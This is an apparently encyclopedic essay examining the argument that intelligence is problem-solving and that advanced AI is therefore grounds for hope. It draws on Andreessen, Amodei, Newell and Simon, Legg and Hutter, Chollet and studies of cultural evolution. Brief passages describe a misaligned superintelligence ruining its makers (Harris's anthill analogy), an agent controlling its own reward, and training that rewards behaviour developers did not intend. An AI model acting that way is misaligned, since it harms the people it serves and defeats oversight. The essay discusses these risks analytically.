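# The claim that intelligence is how humans solve problems, and what it implies for optimism about AI

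## The argument from problem-solving to hope about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of engineering that builds computer systems to do work which takes intelligence when people do it. Many people who are hopeful about it reason from a claim about human beings. Humans solve problems by means of intelligence; advanced AI will supply far more intelligence than the world has ever had; so the world will solve far more of its problems. Investors, heads of AI companies and computer scientists have all put forward some version of this optimistic argument, usually in a sentence or two, and the short form hides how many separate claims it contains. At full length it has five steps:

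1. Intelligence is the general ability to solve problems.
2. Intelligence is how humans solved the problems they have solved.
3. More intelligence would solve more problems.
4. Advanced AI will supply more intelligence.
5. Advanced AI is therefore a reason for hope.

A problem, in this sense, is a gap between a present state and a wanted state that the solver doesn't initially know how to close. Problem-solving ability is the capacity to find ways to reach a given goal across many kinds of task. The argument depends on that breadth. A chess program is excellent at one kind of task, but people don't treat that as a reason to expect a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

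Step 1 is about the meaning of a word. No experiment could refute it, though someone could object that it leaves out something people value in intelligence, such as understanding or good sense. Steps 2, 3 and 4 are factual claims about what caused past achievements, what would happen if intelligence increased, and what machines can do. One of them can be true while another is false. Intelligence could have been necessary for every past success, yet more of it might add little, just as a crop needs water but gains nothing from more once the soil is wet. Step 5 is about value, because having reason for hope means having reason to expect something good. The first four steps do not mention good or bad.

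The word "intelligence" must also mean the same thing in every step of the argument. If it covers whatever it takes to solve problems, including libraries, laboratories and luck, then step 2 is true by definition, but step 4 is very hard to establish because a computer program does not obviously supply all of those things. If it covers only the reasoning and planning that a single mind can do, step 4 is much easier to believe, but step 2 becomes a claim about history that could be false.

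The move from step 4 to step 5 depends on an assumption, usually unstated, that the problems solved will be the right ones. Anyone who wants things to be different has a problem, including a poisoner or a government that wants to track its dissidents. Even when everyone means well, someone has to choose what to work on. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made this point about his own field in Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026): "Asking the right question is the hardest part of science." If he is right, a machine could be superb at finding answers and still not do the hardest part of science.

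### The systems in question

The leading AI systems are large language models, which are very large mathematical functions with adjustable internal settings. A computer adjusts these settings over an enormous body of text until the model predicts well what comes next. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that pass a computer's check, such as a program that works. The trained model can converse, write and reason in text about most subjects. Given access to software such as a browser and a code editor, it can also work as an agent, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. Other systems are more specialized, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. According to Hassabis and Manyika, AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked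 out over decades. DeepMind then used it to predict the shapes of some 200 million more.

Hopes and fears about AI mostly concern what comes after these systems. Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. A superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers or users intend. This is separate from making the system capable, because training rewards behaviour that scores well, which can differ from what the developers wanted.

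### How its proponents put it

Marc Andreessen, an early developer of web browsers who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has stated the argument most boldly. In a 2023 statement to the US Senate, he described intelligence as the lever behind civilisation. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he called intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress" and wrote that AI is "best thought of as a universal problem solver". As evidence, he lists what people invented in response to past problems: electric lighting for darkness, vaccines for pandemics, and, for starvation, the Green Revolution, the twentieth-century spread of high-yield farming.

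The list is weaker support than it looks. Each entry credits technology, so Andreessen needs a further claim to connect technology to intelligence. He says that progress runs on "intelligence and energy", which makes energy a second input. Some entries are also doubtful as solutions. One presents the internet as the answer to isolation, though people who spend all day online can still be lonely. A list of successes also leaves out the problems that clever people failed to solve and those they caused. Andreessen grants that technology creates problems, but he thinks more technology will solve them too.

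In 2026 Andreessen kept the premise but complicated the forecast. In a January interview, *Marc Andreessen: The real AI boom hasn't even started yet* (2026), he described AI as a way of turning sand, the raw material of computer chips, into thought, "the most rare thing in the world". He recalled that three years earlier it had been an open question whether language models could solve problems in medicine, science or law. He now considered it settled, and pointed to new mathematical theorems and to eminent programmers who said that AI coded better than they did. He was now treating step 4 as a description of what machines were already doing. But he also rejected the idea that AI, once it works, simply spreads across the world and changes everything. By June he was warning, according to the summary of his conversation with Navin Girishankar in *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), that many of the biggest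 barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation, policy choices and infrastructure. Andreessen concludes that these barriers should be removed, but they are equally a reason to doubt that thought was ever the only scarce thing.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes a milder version of the argument in his letter *The World Needs More Intelligence* (2024), which asks whether we are better off with more or less intelligence in the world. He argues mainly from cost. Skilled doctors and patient tutors are expensive to hire because raising and training knowledgeable people is expensive, and AI could make such help cheap for everyone. "More intelligence" here means a larger supply of a familiar kind of help, not necessarily minds better than any human's, so Ng's case for hope could hold even if superintelligence never arrived. He also changes step 1 by defining intelligence as the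 ability to apply skills and knowledge "to make good decisions". If "good" means good for the world, the definition already assumes most of the optimistic conclusion, and the hard question becomes whether AI supplies that sort of intelligence (step 4). If "good" means only effective, the definition gives no such support for optimism. The second reading fits his letter better, because he concedes that people can use intelligence for nefarious purposes and that jobs and the sharing of wealth need attention.

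DeepMind's founders based their business plan on this argument. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled telling investors in 2010 that step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to "use it to solve everything else". He said many of them were confused, but the founders meant it. Solving intelligence meant building AGI and, ideally, learning what intelligence is along the way. Hassabis was thinking mainly of the big questions of science and medicine, a narrower goal than "everything else" suggests, although he now expects the uses to spread well beyond them. His personal reason for starting with intelligence was that there were too many great questions for one lifetime, so it made sense to build a tool that would help experts in every field. AlphaFold is his best evidence, but he acknowledged that one such case is too few and said there should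 be twenty. He also said the industry should actually cure cancer instead of talking hypothetically about it.

The most careful statement comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined intelligence as "a general problem-solving capability that can be applied across diverse domains", which is step 1 almost word for word, and acknowledged that researchers dispute whether intelligence is a single thing. He imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He guessed that with that much help, biologists could make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. But he rejected the unlimited form of step 3, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", since experiments take time and other inputs run short.

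Amodei's confidence also fell as the problems became less technical. He was most confident about disease and less so about poverty, because economies depend on human institutions and corruption can defeat good plans. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour peace and democracy, because it can help both sides of a conflict. Amodei, an optimist, thus openly stated the missing assumption about the right problems. That assumption also explains why he presented the whole essay as a picture of what could happen if everything goes right.

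### The same premise among the worried

People who fear advanced AI mostly accept steps 1 to 4, and some put them more strongly than the optimists do. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter whose signatories stated a very strong version of step 2: "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". They thought the end of disease and poverty was conceivable once AI magnified that intelligence. In the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they called for a research programme with alignment near its centre, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories included all three founders of DeepMind, as well as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the danger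 of superintelligence.

Ten years later the same institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it. Signatories can still accept the 2015 premise, because if intelligence is what let humans remake the planet, building a more intelligent rival without knowing how to control it is frightening.

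The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris made that case in his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He asked his audience to grant three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. He defended the second as an optimist might, arguing that intelligence is "our most valuable resource" and that people will keep building because they want to cure cancer and understand economies. He said that a machine only as clever as a team of university researchers, but running a million times faster than a brain, would do about 20,000 years of human-level work in a week.

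Harris sees this as the source of the danger. He observed that humans do not hate ants, but destroy an anthill without a qualm when they want to build on the site. Similarly, a machine far more competent than its makers might ruin them if its goals differed even slightly from theirs. He also thought alignment would not be enough, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still concentrate wealth in a few hands, and even a rumour of one might drive rival states to war.

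Optimists and pessimists about AI, then, both accept the premise. Step 3 is a claim about how much difference intelligence makes. The two sides disagree about whether that difference will be good or bad, which depends on the goals the intelligence serves. A third group does not share the premise. Axios noted in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) that the advocates of a pause and the opponents of limits agree that AI is vastly powerful, while other critics, many of them academics, dismissed both positions as hype. Someone who doubts that more intelligence would change much has less to hope for from AI and less to fear from superintelligence.

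### Three conclusions

A reader who accepts the five steps might take "a reason for hope" to mean that advanced AI could bring great benefits, that it probably will, or that people should build it fast.

The claim that AI *could* bring great benefits requires only that more intelligence would solve some important problems and that AI can supply it. AlphaFold is good evidence for both. Harris and the signatories of the 2015 letter accept that AI could bring these benefits.

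The forecast that AI *probably will* bring great benefits, on balance, depends on more than intelligence. The other things that progress needs must not run short, the gains must reach people, and neither misuse nor a failure of alignment may outweigh them. Andreessen is confident of all this. He expects an overwhelmingly positive long-term effect, according to the summary of his May 2026 conversation with Joe Rogan, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026). Hassabis calls himself a cautious optimist and insists that the outcome is still open. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who considers himself a techno-optimist, objected to the manifesto on this point. He wrote that optimism about technology means working for a good future, including working on the risks, rather than declaring such a future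 inevitable.

Even a confident forecast of AI's benefits does not establish that people should build it fast. That requires comparing the results of building it faster and slower. Suppose that a year's delay forgoes benefits worth *B* and lowers by *d* the probability of a disaster that would do harm *C*. The delay is worthwhile if *d* × *C* is greater than *B*. If the disaster's harm would be a thousand times as large as a year's benefits, the delay breaks even when it lowers the probability of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". He counted *B* but left out *d* × *C*. The omission is harmless only if delay would not lower the probability of disaster, and the manifesto's list of past inventions gives no evidence about that.

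Some benefits also do not depend on taking the fastest route to AGI. Hassabis said at Stanford that he would have preferred scientists to build AGI together in a research facility modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, checking each step as they went. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but in the meantime they would have used what they learned to build specialised systems like AlphaFold and apply them to disease. In McDowell's transcript, he instead describes a race between companies on top of a race between countries, in which any developer that takes more time over safety gives an advantage to those that do not.

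## What it means to define intelligence as problem-solving

Step 1 of the optimistic argument, that intelligence is the general ability to solve problems, is much older than the present hopes about AI. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, wrote some of the earliest problem-solving programs in the 1950s and built a theory of human thought around them. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), they said that we measure a system's intelligence by "its ability to achieve stated ends" in the face of whatever difficulties the task presents. Because the ends are "stated", someone has to supply them before the solving starts.

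### Solving as search

On this account, stating a problem requires a test for recognising solutions and a generator for producing candidates. A person has a problem when they know the test but can't immediately produce anything that passes it. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, but nobody knows a procedure that generates only winning moves, so players have to consider various moves and estimate where each would lead.

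Newell and Simon described problem solving as a search through a problem space. The space has a start state, a goal state and a set of operators, the permitted actions that turn one state into another. Most such spaces are far too large to search completely. In *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell reported that their program the Logic Theorist typically searched about 50 branches to find its harder proofs in symbolic logic. If it had tried everything, the number of possibilities to examine would have had hundreds or thousands of digits. It searched so few branches because it used heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing what to try next.

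Means-ends analysis is one very general heuristic. The solver compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks for an operator that would reduce it. If something prevents the solver from using that operator, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal, which the solver pursues in the same way.

*Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) illustrates the method with a puzzle that a nine-year-old girl solved aloud in two minutes. Three men want to cross a river. Large weighs 200 pounds, Medium 120 and Small 80, and their boat holds only 200 pounds. In the start state, the men and the boat are on the near bank, and in the goal state, all three men are on the far bank. The only operator is to sail one or more men across from the bank where the boat is, within the weight limit.

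| Crossing | Who sails | Near bank afterwards | Far bank afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium and Small go over | Large | Medium, Small, boat | This puts the most men across |
| 2 | Small comes back | Large, Small, boat | Medium | Large needs the boat |
| 3 | Large goes over | Small | Large, Medium, boat | Large has still to cross |
| 4 | Medium comes back | Medium, Small, boat | Large | Small needs the boat |
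| 5 | Medium and Small go over | Nobody | Large, Medium, Small, boat | All three are across |

Crossings 2 and 4 each take a man away from his destination. A solver who accepted only moves that brought the goal closer would get stuck after the first crossing. The girl kept going because fetching the boat had become a goal in itself.

VanLehn gave the same instructions to a man of 60, who answered at once that it would take two trips, since the men weighed 400 pounds and the boat carried 200. When the experimenter asked how the boat got back, he supposed there was a system of ropes. He didn't set up the problem as the girl had until he heard that someone had to row the boat back. His arithmetic was correct, but at first he was solving a different problem. Ohlsson (2012) judges that heuristic search is still the centrepiece of what psychologists know about how people solve unfamiliar problems,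 but calls the theory "seriously incomplete" because it remains an open question where problem spaces and search strategies come from.

Simon was well aware of the gap. He and Newell had built a program called the General Problem Solver, and Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed what it required before it could begin:

1. a description of the solution, or a test for it
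2. terms for describing the start, the goal and the states between
3. operators, with the conditions for using each one
4. a set of differences between states, with tests to detect them
5. a table showing which operators reduce which differences.

Few problems outside a laboratory have this form. An architect designing a house starts with no definite test of a good design and no complete list of possible shapes and materials. Even a careful model does not fully predict how the building will behave. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked. Simon concluded that problems become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". He still thought machines could solve such problems, because he expected the same kinds of search to help with the preparation. But he accepted that much of the effort goes into structuring a problem and only a fraction into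 solving it afterwards.

His point bears on how far success in one area supports hope in another. There is a fairly clear test for whether a drug cures an infection, but people disagree about what would count as a fair tax system, and some accounts of wisdom begin from intractable problems like this. An AI system that does superbly on problems with checkable answers has shown that it can do the search. It would take separate evidence to show whether it can also supply the five items on Simon's list for a problem that nobody has yet clearly defined.

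### A measure for any agent

Newell and Simon explained how a solver works but gave no scale for comparing one solver with another. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's intelligence is

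Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
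- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over the ways things might go.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight than complex ones, halving the weight with each extra bit of complexity. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, so it scores 0.45 + 0.0125 = 0.4625. Agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0, so it scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. Agent A is rated more intelligent, although Agent B earns more total reward.

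Legg and Hutter defend the weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. A complicated formula also fits all four numbers and gives 58, but intelligence tests treat 10 as correct, and most people would agree. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because B would beat A if the weights were equal.

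Nobody can calculate a real agent's score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition for later practical tests to approximate. It still gives sensible results in clear cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others.

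The reward always comes from the environment, because an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum for ever, which Legg and Hutter compare to a person taking drugs. But this means the formula does not depend on whether the reward is worth having. One simulated laboratory might reward an agent for every compound that cures a disease, and another, equally complex, for every compound that causes one. Excelling in the second would count as much towards the agent's intelligence as excelling in the first. Step 1, in its most exact form, therefore implies nothing about which goals an agent has. The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is a stronger claim, because it is about which minds are possible and not just about what a word means.

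### Learning, and what psychologists add

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its results. They would accept one that looked up every answer in an enormous table, provided that it succeeded widely enough. François Chollet, who was an AI researcher at Google when he wrote on the subject, thinks that how a system acquired its skill matters most. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or adding large amounts of training data. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days.

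Chollet defines intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that neither they nor their developers knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. A full comparison also accounts for how much the new tasks differ from the practice. On this view, skill is only the product of intelligence, as a chess program is the product of its programmer's intelligence.

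Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test for this while relying as little as possible on acquired knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a later version, measures efficiency with a single number that compares how many actions a system and a person each need to solve an unfamiliar environment. A program that solved the environment in ten times as many actions as a person would score well below human level on efficiency.

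*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects to the whole approach on the grounds that puzzles of one kind may measure only a talent for puzzles of that kind. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) favors Chollet's definition but questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning. Chollet could largely accept that doubt, since he says that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to guide research.

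Which definition suits an optimist depends on the problem. Chollet grants that performance on a fixed task is the right measure when that task is all anyone wants. A drug helps a patient just as much if the system that found it needed a lot of training data, and AlphaFold's predictions are no less useful because it learned from many known structures. Efficient learning matters more when data is scarce, as with a new disease or a question that permits only a few expensive experiments. AI's success on well-documented tasks is therefore a stronger reason for optimism about other well-documented tasks than about poorly documented ones.

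Psychologists usually define intelligence more broadly. Legg and Hutter quote a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted in 1994 and 52 experts signed. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves solving problems, but also reasoning, planning, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, thought the fundamental faculty was "judgement, otherwise called good sense". Howard Gardner divides intelligence into several separate intelligences, which include musical ability, control of the body and insight into oneself and other people. But psychologists disagree, and Walter Bingham's 1937 definition, the ability "to solve new problems", is consistent with Andreessen's view.

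Legg and Hutter reply that their definition already covers the abilities on the longer lists. Reasoning, planning and learning allow people to reach goals, so anyone who lacked them would score lower. They see no need to name the abilities, because a machine might reach the same goals with different ones. This reply is fair if the abilities matter only for their results. It would not satisfy someone who thinks that understanding a complex idea is part of being intelligent, whether or not it helps achieve a goal.

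Moving between the broad human notion of intelligence and the narrow one is also risky in practice. Nobody is born knowing chess, so, as Chollet points out, a person who plays it superbly must have used a general ability to learn, which would also have served for many other things. The same inference fails for a program, because its developers may have aimed at chess from the start. Newell argued in 1973 that chess involved planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning. That is true of people, but Deep Blue won by other means, and its victory taught researchers little about human thought. Likewise, a high mark in a medical examination is better evidence of general ability in a student than in a machine.

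### The charge of empty definition

The claim that intelligence is how humans solve problems is true by definition if every difficulty counts as a problem and intelligence is whatever overcomes difficulties. It is easy to define a problem broadly. VanLehn remarks that "virtually any human activity can be viewed as the solving of a problem", and the philosopher Karl Popper went further with his maxim that all life is problem solving.

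Suppose malaria disappears from a village. If engineers drained the marsh where the mosquitoes bred, intelligence solved the problem. If a drought dried up the marsh, a defender of the claim could call the drought a kind of intelligence, or say that malaria had not been a problem in the relevant sense. If terms can be redefined this way, no event could count against the claim, and it wouldn't help anyone predict what more intelligence would bring. Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible events.

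His maxim is a good test case because he meant it to cover all living things, which deal with their difficulties by trial and error. It doesn't help the optimist with step 2, which singles out intelligence as the source of human success, though it may be an illuminating way to look at biology. Legg and Hutter observe that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Chollet adds that biological evolution and markets also fit common definitions of intelligence, although hardly anyone calls them intelligent. If problem-solving includes all of this, then much of it happens without anything that Andreessen or Amodei proposes to build.

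The charge succeeds against the loose version of the claim but not against Newell and Simon, who distinguish solving a problem from solving it intelligently. Their example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. One could try random numbers for X until one fit, but they say nobody would call that intelligent. A better solver subtracts CX from both sides, then B, then divides by A − C, and gets X = (D − B)/(A − C) without a wrong turn. Intelligence shows in how much search the solver avoids. At the time of their lecture, chess programs sometimes examined a million branches or more before a move, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred.

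Newell and Simon also specify when intelligence would make no difference. If the solutions to a problem are scattered at random among the candidates, no solver can do better than another except by luck. A safe with a random six-digit combination has a million possibilities, and anyone who can only try them one by one will need about half a million attempts on average, however intelligent they are. Intelligence helps only when the problem has some pattern and the solver can detect it and adjust the search accordingly. The claim therefore does rule something out, and it makes step 3 depend on how much usable pattern there is in the problems that remain.

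Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from success. They describe a game in which a stranger points to twenty banknotes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for each yes and nothing for each no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes every time, but if the player says yes to that one, the stranger pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Intelligence means choosing what is likely to work, which is why their formula uses expected reward, and a record of past successes will always contain some luck.

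These distinctions suggest a way to make step 2 testable. Researchers could define the problem and what counts as a solution in advance, measure the solvers' ability on other tasks, and then check whether abler solvers did better when everyone had the same time, money and inherited knowledge. If they did no better, the claim would be false for that kind of problem. Understood as a testable claim, step 2 is about history, and the optimist has to defend it against luck, wealth and inherited techniques as rival explanations of what people have achieved.

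### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Steps 3 and 4 of the optimistic argument refer to "more" intelligence, as if it were a quantity like electric power. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that this is a mistake, because intelligence is a complex of many kinds of thinking that don't share a single scale. If there were such a scale, he says, zoologists could use it to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and they can't. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator is better than any person at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and that AI will produce many unfamiliar kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

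He adds an argument from engineering: every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind could not do each task as well as a mind specialised for it. He notes that, two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outdo people at every physical task, yet no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, answered a similar complaint from another critic in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks that ordinary concepts are bundles of useful correlations and that intelligence is no worse a concept than strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother means that he would beat her at weightlifting, boxing, wrestling and much else. We can find this true and useful without believing in a single essence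 of strength. The word stops being useful when the comparison is close. Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing but lose to him at weightlifting, and there may be no further fact about which of them is stronger. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

Alexander cites the SAT, the American college entrance test, as evidence that the abilities in the bundle tend to go together. Scores on its verbal and mathematical parts have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. Squaring 0.72 gives about 0.52, so one score statistically accounts for about half of the variation in the other, which is a strong connection but leaves room for many exceptions. Many psychologists accept a similar model, with one general factor above more specialised abilities.

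But correlations between people's abilities do not show that anyone can increase all those abilities at once. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs because both depend on general health, but a factory robot can have a strong arm and no legs. Alexander has better evidence from AI itself. OpenAI's GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 and GPT-2 on both the verbal and math parts of the SAT, and he credits larger networks and more training data, not separate programs for words and numbers. This is hard to reconcile with Kelly's expectation that most new minds would be small and specialised. That description fits AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, much better than it fits a single language model that writes software, proves theorems and translates between languages.

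Even a broad ability is general only within limits. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and throwing, but no amount of fitness would let them survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms, which always goes to the farthest point next. Chollet infers that general intelligence is always intelligence over some range of tasks, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds.

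Kelly's objection partly holds in their toy case. Agent A was ahead by 0.4 in the simple environment, and agent B by 0.9 in the complex one. A therefore scores higher overall only if the simple environment has more than 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, times the weight of the complex one. Legg and Hutter give it four times the weight. Someone who cared mainly about the complex environment could reasonably call B more intelligent, and the formula would not prove them wrong. But an agent that earned 0.95 in both environments would score higher than A under any positive weights.

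"Smarter than humans" therefore has a clear meaning when a system is better than people at every task on an agreed list, as does "more intelligence" when a new system is better than the old one at every task. Kelly is right about mixed cases, where the forecast depends on which abilities have improved. A system that gets much better at proving theorems but no better at designing experiments will do more for mathematics than for medicine.

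## How far intelligence explains human achievement

Step 2 of the optimistic argument is that humans solved their past problems through intelligence. Nobody seriously denies that intelligence was necessary, but researchers disagree about how much of the credit belongs to individual reasoning and how much to cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people build up over generations beyond what any one person could invent. The debate has focused mainly on hunter-gatherers, because people had already spread to almost every habitat on land while they lived by hunting and gathering.

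### Two accounts of human success

In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that humans gained an enormous advantage over the organisms they eat by reasoning about causes and effects. Almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which would do better to keep it. Plants therefore evolve poisons, prey animals evolve speed or armour, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences. Humans could invent a trap, or a way to remove a poison, within one lifetime, while their prey could respond only at the pace of natural selection. Pinker calls this role in the ecosystem, or niche, the cognitive niche.

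He credits solitary reasoning, cooperation with people outside the family, and language, which lets people share what they know. One of his examples is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, using a method that is partly inherited and partly improvised. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance, fan smoke into it, seal the other exits and listen at the ground for movement before they dig. Once, after several unsuccessful holes, a hunter tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. His companions heard the knot knocking underground, dug at that spot and found the armadillo.

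In *The cultural niche* (2011), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and his colleagues Richerson and Henrich think that Pinker overestimates the role of improvisation. They accept that people are probably cleverer than chimpanzees, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. Their example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, who needed layered caribou clothing with waterproof seams, snow houses, stone lamps that burned seal fat, and harpoons with detachable heads to survive a winter. They also needed powerful bows to hunt caribou, but had no good bow wood, so they lashed a web of sinew to the backs of short bows made from driftwood, horn or antler.

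On this account, such tools improve because people copy whoever is most successful and occasionally change something. A young hunter whose uncle's bow shoots farther might copy its thickness, taper and sinew plaiting, though only the plaiting makes it shoot farther. The better plaiting spreads even if nobody knows why it works.

Pinker's side could reply that copying just spreads the effort of an intelligent discovery over many people. Boyd and colleagues answer with an evolutionary model, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose the right technique for present conditions yields 10 units of food and working it out takes effort worth 3, so anyone who does so gains 7. A rare imitator skips that work and gains almost 10, so imitation spreads. But conditions change, and the more imitators there are, the more often they copy someone whose technique is out of date. Imitation stops spreading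 when copied techniques work only 70% of the time, because imitators then also gain 7 on average, and everyone is as well off as before anyone imitated. Culture makes a population more successful only if it also improves what people discover, for example by letting each generation build on the bows it inherits.

The two accounts make different predictions about what skilled people understand. If reasoning produced the bow and people passed the reasoning on, good bow-makers should know why their bows work. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris and Brian Wood tested this with 64 skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. They asked the men how various changes to a bow, such as a longer distance between the string and the wood, would affect the speed of the arrow. The men made excellent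 bows but only partly understood why they worked, and the older men knew no more than the younger ones. But the researchers also found that the men were more likely to understand the effects of some features of the bow than others, and Harris concluded that the two accounts are compatible.

### Stranded explorers and forgotten kayaks

Boyd and colleagues' best-known case is the expedition that Sir John Franklin led in 1845 to find a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. He had two ships, a select crew, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the men tried to escape on foot. All 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, as Boyd recounts in *Culture*, an essay for the Leakey Foundation. The Netsilik, a Central Inuit people, had raised families on the same island for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen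 arrived there in 1903 and, according to Boyd and colleagues, made a point of learning from the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from animal skins, catch seals and drive dog sleds. He and his crew survived two winters and completed the route.

The British sailors had the same natural intelligence as the Netsilik and two years in which to use it, so their deaths are good evidence that intelligence couldn't quickly replace inherited knowledge. But the two groups differed in culture and had much the same intelligence, so comparing them can't show how much difference intelligence makes among people who share a culture. The sailors may also have faced a harder task than the Netsilik. Boyd and colleagues call the island rich in animals, but they also describe Central Inuit territory as harsh and unproductive even by Arctic standards, and say the groups who lived there were small. The island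 might not have fed 129 men travelling together, whatever they knew. Amundsen had far fewer people to feed, and his decision to learn from the Netsilik was itself an intelligent solution to his problem.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and the survivors, by custom, buried the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, fishing spears, and bows and arrows. The survivors remembered that these tools had existed and had good reason to want them back, because without them they could not hunt caribou or efficiently catch the plentiful fish in the streams. For about 40 years they failed to reinvent the tools, and their numbers fell. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make them. The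 Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population grew again.

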